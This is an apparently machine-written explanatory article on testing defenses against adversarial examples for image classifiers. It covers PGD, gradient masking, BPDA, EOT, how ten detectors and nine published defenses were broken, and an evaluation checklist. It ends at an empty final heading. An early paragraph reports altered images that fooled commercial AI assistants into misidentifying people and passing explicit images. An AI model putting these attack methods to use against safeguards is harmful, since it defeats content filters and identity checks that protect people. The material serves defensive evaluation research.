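# Standardized and adaptive evaluation of defenses against adversarial examples

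## What robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for a person to see could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. An attacker computes the change from one network, but it often works on others too, including ones trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks, have the same weakness.

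The practical stakes of adversarial examples looked small until people began asking AI assistants to judge pictures for them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using a decade-old technique and public image-recognition models, then showed them to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants mistake one person for another or let explicit images through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

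Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are changes to a model or its training meant to prevent errors on adversarial examples, but have had trouble telling which ones work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that most papers proposing a defense turn out to be wrong soon after publication. The figure usually in dispute is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Researchers cannot measure it the way they measure an ordinary test score, though it looks like one.

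### Threat models and budgets

Robust accuracy is defined only for a given threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The standards agency NIST (2025) organizes its official terminology for attacks on machine learning in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

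An attacker may seek any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify malware as harmless and gains nothing when it flags a harmless program.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights, to black-box, where the attacker sees only outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which treats the method as public and allows only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, to stay hidden. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

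Capabilities are where the numbers come in. An attacker who could redraw the whole picture would always win, so the threat model sets a perturbation budget, written ε, as the largest change it allows. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

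The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less for the others.

The usual budgets depend on the data set. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, set the budgets at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale.

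The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equally severe. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colors for each of 1,024 pixels), and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that ℓ2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. A robust accuracy of 70% under one budget is therefore not equivalent to 70% under the other, and a defense paper's robust accuracy can't be interpreted without the norm and the ε.

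These thresholds rest on the assumption that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, which holds for most images but not all. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that a standard set of attacks had altered within the 8/255 budget to fool a very robust model. People in this small study matched the original label only about 90% of the time, because it no longer fitted roughly a tenth of the images. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore probably not a sensible target.

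A more general criticism is that real attackers don't have to limit themselves to small pixel changes. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues agree, and call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited. They defend it because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. For this reason, a low score is more informative than a high one.

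### Why testing means searching

For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted changes (for instance, all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 that keep the pixel values between 0 and 1), and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if even one δ in Δ makes the classifier wrong. Since δ = 0 is permitted, an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the classifier gets right.

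Ordinary accuracy is an average, which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples can estimate well, but such samples are of very little use for estimating a minimum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. Someone who tests it a million times has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost always conclude that it never fails. However, an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one failure.

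An evaluator also cannot test every allowed change to an image. Even if the attacker uses only integer pixel values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 leaves 17 choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. That gives about 17³⁰⁷² altered versions of one image, a number with about 3,780 digits.

In general, a cleverer method cannot avoid the enumeration. Most image classifiers use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. An exact method may have to sort through the combinations of units that are on and off. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier exact methods that could take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden units, which is tiny for an image classifier. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect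 to find an efficient algorithm that solves every case. Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the answer can be hard. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest successful change, measured by the sum of the individual changes, to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network of n units.

So evaluators attack the model instead. An attack A takes an image and returns one permitted altered version, A(x). If the model gets that version wrong, the question is settled for this image, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. If the model gets it right, the attack has ruled out one point among an astronomical number. Counting the images that survive therefore gives

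$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The robust accuracy that papers report is an upper bound on the true value, and how close it is depends on the attack. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, by proving that no permitted change alters the prediction. A weak attack fails on images that a stronger one would get misclassified, so the model looks more robust than it is. The researchers who propose a defense usually run the first attack on it, which creates an awkward incentive because any weakness in their attack raises their own score.

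### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic attack in the field, and most stronger attacks derive from it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard. PGD uses the same calculus that trains a network, but instead of adjusting the weights to lower the error, it keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to raise the error.

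The attack first needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and how steeply. Next comes a step of size α. Under an ℓ∞ budget each value has its own separate allowance, so the attack moves every value by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign and ignores the steepness. Finally the projection, written Π, puts any value that has left the permitted range back at the nearest edge of it. In one line:

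$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

The attack repeats this a few to a thousand times, usually starting from a random point inside the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it exceeds ε.

A made-up picture with two pixels shows the mechanics. Let the pixels have the values (100, 150) on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 5. The model knows two classes, cat and dog, and the picture shows a cat. If u and v are the changes to the two pixels, the model computes the score

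m = 5 − 0.8u − 0.3v + 0.1uv

and answers "cat" when m is positive, with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). To keep the arithmetic short, the attack starts at the original picture.

At the start, the gradient of the loss is about (+0.005, +0.002). Both components are positive, so both pixels go up by 5, to (105, 155). The model still classifies the image as "cat", but with less confidence. The gradient there is (+0.036, −0.024). Because of the uv term, raising the second pixel would now lower the loss, so the next step leads to (110, 150). The first pixel is then 10 above its original value, and the projection reduces it to 108. The model classifies the image at (108, 150) as "dog".

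| Picture | Pixels | Score m | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (100, 150) | 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| PGD, after step 1 | (105, 155) | 2.0 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| PGD, after step 2 and projection | (108, 150) | −1.4 | 19.8% | 1.620 |
| One single step of size 8 | (108, 158) | 2.6 | 93.1% | 0.072 |

The last row shows a cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole budget in one step from the original picture. Because it follows only the first gradient, it ends up in the wrong corner and fails. An evaluator who had run only FGSM would have recorded this picture as robust. With two pixels, one can check all 289 permitted whole-number pictures and find that the worst is (108, 142), which PGD reaches after two more steps. That check is impossible with 3,072 values, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point or even a bad one.

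A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against three attacks of increasing strength, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. They also mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 after testing against FGSM alone. That figure cannot be the true robust accuracy, because a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray.

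Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think twenty-step PGD was strong enough. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were so similar that they conjectured no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own kind of model. When Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested the group's released CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, its reported robust accuracy fell modestly, from 47.04% to 44.04%. But PGD needs gradients that lead it toward adversarial examples, and some models have adversarial examples that their gradients don't help find, a problem known as gradient masking.

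### Adversarial training

The defense that has held up best is to train on the attack. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the current state of the network for each batch of training images, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

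where the attacker picks δ to raise the loss and the developer picks the weights θ to lower it. The attack used in training has to be a good one. When they trained with FGSM at the larger budgets, the network learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples and had no robustness at all against PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, saw a related failure in later work: several defenses that added a new idea to adversarial training came out less robust than adversarial training alone.

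In 2020 Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still credits it with the strongest robustness against actual attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built that robust model in *MeanSparse* by damping small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network, which improved on the previous record by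 about one and a half percentage points.

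## How a defense can stop an attack without being robust

Gradient masking lets a defense stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and showed why masking protects poorly. An attacker can train a substitute model on the defended model's outputs, compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and use them against the defended model.

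Defensive distillation is the classic case, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) explain how it works in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. During training, the developer divides the network's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. Dropping the division after training makes the scores about T times larger. With T = 100, the score of the original cat picture in the two-pixel example above would rise from 5 to 500. The probability of "cat" would then be about 10⁻²¹⁷ below 1, a difference that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss has this difference as a factor, so it is also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's answers, so it still classifies the picture at (108, 150) as a dog.

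On real networks, distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers took gradients of the scores instead of the probabilities. Brendel and colleagues attacked distilled networks without using gradients. Their attack starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it toward the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. It needed changes of similar size for distilled and ordinary networks.

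Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks so confident after ordinary training that their probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0, which again gave zero gradients. A different loss, like the one in AutoAttack, avoids this problem. A network can also learn to mask. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that training on one-step attacks makes the loss curve sharply around the data points, so the gradient at the original picture points in a direction that is useless to an attacker. This probably explains why the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no robustness against PGD.

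In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) focused on defenses whose design inevitably causes gradient masking. They sorted the resulting "obfuscated gradients" into three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and showed how to get around each.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with jumps in it. Suppose a developer protects the cat-and-dog model f with a preprocessor g that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 5. The defended model computes f(g(x)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

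$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where J_g(x) is the table of slopes of g at x. Rounding is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. Its slopes are all zero, so the whole product is zero, whatever f does. A random starting point doesn't help, except by luck, because the gradient is zero there as well.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A network's gradient takes two passes to compute: a forward pass, which turns the picture into a loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes of all the layers together. BPDA runs the real g on the forward pass. On the backward pass it uses the slopes of a smooth function s that roughly resembles g:

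$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Most preprocessors that clean up an image change it only slightly, so the simplest choice is s(x) = x. Its derivative is the identity, so the formula reduces to the gradient of the undefended model at the processed image.

The table shows both attacks on the rounded model, with the same budget of 8 and step size of 5 as before. BPDA's first step raises both pixels from the original picture to (105, 155). Its second step raises the first pixel again and brings the second back down.

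| Attack | Picture | After rounding | Score m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any number of steps | (100, 150) | (100, 150) | 5.0 | cat |
| BPDA, after step 1 | (105, 155) | (105, 155) | 2.0 | cat |
| BPDA, after step 2 and projection | (108, 150) | (110, 150) | −3.0 | dog |

PGD finds no adversarial example, but the defense has made the model less robust. The picture at (108, 150) scored −1.4 without rounding, and rounding increases the attacker's change from 8 to 10.

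Thermometer encoding is a real defense of this type. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged but occasionally flips an entry. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense with BPDA, replacing the k-th of l entries, on the backward pass only, with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which starts to rise where the real entry jumps. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas an attack that the defense's inventors had designed for encoded images reduced it only to 50%.

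The attack works much better when the substitution affects only the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective, and a similar attack on another defense failed completely. The attacker has to know what the real defense does to the current image, but can tolerate some error in the direction of the next step.

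BPDA can also help tell masking from robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defense, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA with a second network as the smooth stand-in. Two compressors that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy to the same adaptive attacks. For one of these, plain PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack or close to it, as one would expect if the gradients were sound. At the large budget of 16/255, however, BPDA sometimes did better.

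### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices every time they classify an image. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each image to a random size and placing it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame. The attacker knows the procedure but not which size and position will come next. PGD computes each gradient for one size and position and takes a step suited to them, but the model then classifies the image at a different size and position.

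The defense's inventors had evidence that this works. Even when they allowed only four positions, adversarial examples that an iterative attack had computed for one position transferred poorly to the others. But an attacker does not have to settle for one position. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average over the draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big)$$

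Here T is the distribution of random transformations, and t₁ to tₙ are fresh draws from T at every step. The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make adversarial examples that survive a change of camera angle.

The researchers who proposed random resizing had tried an attack similar to expectation over transformation (EOT), using a small, fixed set of patterns. It left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images that the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". According to Athalye and colleagues, the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its few patterns. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

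Averaging the gradient is not always enough to break a randomized defense, and attackers also make mistakes. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposed randomly switching off units inside the network, with the most active ones more likely to be kept, and scaling up those that remain. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws and reported 0% accuracy. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) retracted the attack. Carlini's re-implementation had left out a step in which the defense averages its output over many passes. To restore normal accuracy without that step, he had set the pruning much weaker than the inventors prescribed.

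Against the correct version, the old attack reached its target class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the pruned network forward and took gradients through the unpruned one, a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion was still right, although the evidence for it had been wrong, and the error was found only because both groups had published their code. Dhillon and Carlini also warn that careless use of BPDA often weakens an attack, because its gradient is incorrect by construction.

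### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defenses clean up an image through a long series of steps, each using the output of the one before. The gradient then includes the product of the slopes of all the steps. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a thousand factors of 1.1 to about 10⁴¹. The gradient can therefore be too small or too large for an attacker to use, even though every step is smooth.

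*PixelDefend* (2017) uses a generative model, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is. It goes through the picture one value at a time, replacing each with the most probable value within a set distance. This is meant to move adversarial examples, which are assumed to be improbable images, back toward normal ones. The paper also reports an attack on the whole system, which chained all the steps into one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours the attack had produced 100 images identical to the originals. The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial examples for PixelDefend are hard to find. In the rounding example, however, an attack also returns its input unchanged, even though the model has adversarial examples well inside the budget. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the long chain and cut PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 accuracy from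 the claimed 46% to 9%.

They also proposed a remedy specifically for this kind of masking, called reparameterization. If a defense g moves every picture onto some set of "normal" pictures, the attacker can search within that set from the start. Formally, one writes x = h(z) with a smooth function h such that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The defense then leaves the attacker's pictures unchanged, and the attack needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), without the long computation.

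*Defense-GAN* (2018) presents a defense that stopped an attack because its search was imprecise. The defense uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. It searches for the list whose image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead of the input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. The actual search changed the images enough to make the attack fail. BPDA worked better but still left the defense with 55% accuracy, compared with a claimed 96%.

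Carlini posed the rest as an open challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues solved it in a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They searched over z for an image near the original that still fooled the classifier after small random shifts, averaging over the shifts as in EOT. With the same budget and settings, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%. Part of its apparent robustness was therefore an accidental result of an imprecise search, and it lasted about a year.

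### Ten detectors, 2017

The work that made the field distrust its own evaluations began with detectors, which recognize adversarial examples and reject them. Researchers had turned to detectors by 2017, after many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the detectors they tested, which came from seven recent papers.

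Carlini and Wagner first tested the methods against an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists but uses a strong attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their inventors believed. One of the six, which reads the network's internal signals, had caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

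Next they assumed an attacker who knows the detector. Such an attacker needs an image that fools the classifier and keeps the detector quiet. Carlini and Wagner merged the two goals by treating the alarm as an extra class. If Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j out of N, and D(x) is positive when the detector raises the alarm, the extra class gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_{j} Z(x)_j$$

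The extra class in G has the highest score when the detector's output D(x) is positive, and one of the ordinary classes does when it is negative. The attacker can then run a standard attack on G as if it were a single classifier. On handwritten digits, this succeeded every time against a detector that had caught 98% of the strong attack's examples, with changes only about 10% larger than for an unprotected network.

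Several detectors responded to something other than what makes an example adversarial. One relied on unusual statistical components in the images. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it was in effect measuring the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly gray after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

The hardest detector to beat switches off random units, runs the network repeatedly and checks whether the answers disagree. The merged attack failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the attack's loss over many random versions of the network, much as EOT does, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes were five times as large as for an unprotected CIFAR-10 network, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the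 only defense of the ten that they had not completely broken. An evaluator who had stopped after the first informed attack would have reported a much better result for the detector.

### Nine defenses, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. (One was a detection method that its inventors did not intend as a defense.) Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and Defense-GAN partly, each within the threat model specified in the defense's own paper.

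| Defense | Data set | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Detection by distance to neighboring examples | CIFAR-10 | none claimed | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | one-step attacks only | 0% (0.1% after the 2020 correction) |
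| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 96% | 55% (3% in later work) |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table shows how far each defense fell but does not rank them. The two defenses that held up are both forms of adversarial training. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding gave the highest claimed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 80%, but the real result was worse than with adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network on their own weak attack, so it learned to resist only that attack.

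Some researchers presented the masking as an advantage of their defenses. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) attributed the strength of their best methods, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean images, to their randomness and lack of a usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle the missing derivative.

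Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, independently reached the same conclusion with an attack that never computes a gradient, which suggests that these results don't depend on the particular tricks in the 2018 study. The attack compares the loss at two pictures on opposite sides of the current one, a small but finite distance apart, and repeats this in many random directions to estimate which direction increases the loss. Plateaus don't stop this attack if the two pictures land on different steps. In the rounding example, (96, 146) gets a score of 13 and (104, 154) gets a score of 2, so raising both pixels hurts the model.

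With this attack, PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 (Uesato and colleagues had standardized the test conditions, hence the different starting figure). Random resizing fell from 36% to below 1% on ImageNet, and a defense outside the ICLR group, which removes noise with a trained network, from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training stayed at about 47%. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack finds its "obscurity" to that attack:

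$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, A)$$

Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity, and for these defenses the bound accounted for nearly all of the reported accuracy.

The 2017 and 2018 studies both found that most inventors had tested their defenses only with static attacks, meaning standard attacks applied unchanged to every defense. They had not considered what an attacker who knew the defense would do differently. An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defense. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, inventors had tried adaptive attacks on almost none of the defenses in the 2017 study and about a third of those in the 2018 study. Even the inventors who did try, as with PixelDefend and random resizing, tended to stop when their attack failed or seemed to need too much computation, and to conclude that the defense was robust.

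## The evaluation checklist and tests for a failed attack

In February 2019, a year after the study of the nine ICLR defenses, Nicholas Carlini and eight co-authors published a guide meant to catch bad evaluations before publication. Its core is a checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations whose flaw that check would have revealed.

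*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), a web page that the guide replaced, uses a cipher to explain why stopping known attacks proves little. Suppose a cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker reads messages by moving the letters 13 places back. The designer responds by moving letters 14 places instead. The known attack now fails, but the cipher is no safer, because the attacker only has to change one number. Carlini added that the defenses in well over half of the roughly 200 defense papers then online already stopped attackers limited to existing methods.

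### An attacker who knows the defense

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knows everything about the defense except a small secret. The guide requires that this secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. The random size and position in the resizing defense meet both conditions because the model draws new ones for every image. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to the model's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what output to expect can recover the vector by comparing that output with the observed one.

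This principle rules out the "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that a defense exists. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against such an attacker in 2017. According to the guide, they did so only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they regret not making that clear and don't want other researchers to cite their paper as a precedent.

Attackers must also stay within the defense's stated threat model. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, fooling the defense with an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is a useful finding but doesn't refute the claim.

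### The three tiers

The checklist groups its items roughly into flaws severe enough to invalidate any claim of robustness, pitfalls that apply only to some kinds of defense, and checks for rarer cases. The table lists the main items and the mistake each one catches.

| Tier | Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Attack the whole defense, end to end | The attack targets the bare classifier, and another component undoes the change |
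| Severe | Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing | The attack is stuck, so more freedom doesn't help it |
| Severe | Confirm that many steps beat a single step | The iterative attack has a bug or gets trapped |
| Severe | Confirm that white-box attacks beat black-box ones | The gradients mislead the attacker |
| Severe | Report clean accuracy | The defense ruins the model for ordinary use, or rejects too many ordinary images |
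| Pitfall | Double the number of iterations | The attack stopped too early |
| Pitfall | Try attacks that need no gradients, and examples from a similar model | Gradient masking |
| Pitfall | Average over the defense's random choices | The attack prepares for one draw and meets another |
| Pitfall | Approximate the steps that have no derivative | The gradient is zero or undefined |
| Special case | Remove parts of the defense and attack what is left | Something other than the intended defense blocks the attack |
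| Special case | Try a new attack on models known to be weak | The attack would fail against anything |

The budget check works because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a correct attack can't do worse with the larger budget. It must also succeed completely once the budget is large enough. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 makes most images unrecognizable. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no model can have a larger margin than that on most digits. In the rounding example of the previous section, PGD gets a zero gradient at the original picture and never moves, so accuracy would be the same at every budget, which is impossible with a working attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a milder case in one of its ballot-reading networks, where a version of PGD did not steadily improve as the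 budget grew.

A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, because the attacker has the gradients as well as everything a black-box attacker has. If the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is failing because its gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, because a white-box attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on some images where a black-box attack succeeds. They also warn that gradient-free attacks can fail, and that the most common reason was that the model was randomized.

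Adversarial examples from a similar undefended model are useful because the attacker can find them without using the defended model's misleading loss. The guide suggests training the undefended model on the same data and, if the defense adds layers to an existing network, attacking that network first.

The guide's main test for iterative attacks is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Saving computation is a poor reason to stop sooner, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

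For randomized defenses, the guide recommends first holding the random choices constant and attacking that version. If the attack fails, it probably has a bug. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness, and the attack's success rate should start to drop.

One of the special-case items concerns how to add up results from several attacks. Suppose attack A fools a model on half of the images and attack B fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both always wins. The evaluator should therefore take the worst result for each image and only then average. If a runs over the attacks tried, the two ways of counting compare as follows:

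$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The left side is the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. It also lets evaluators rank two defenses when each looks better against a different attack.

The checklist puts releasing the code and the trained model in the severe tier because re-evaluation depends on it. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. In 2019, only one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

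### Why passing the checks is not enough

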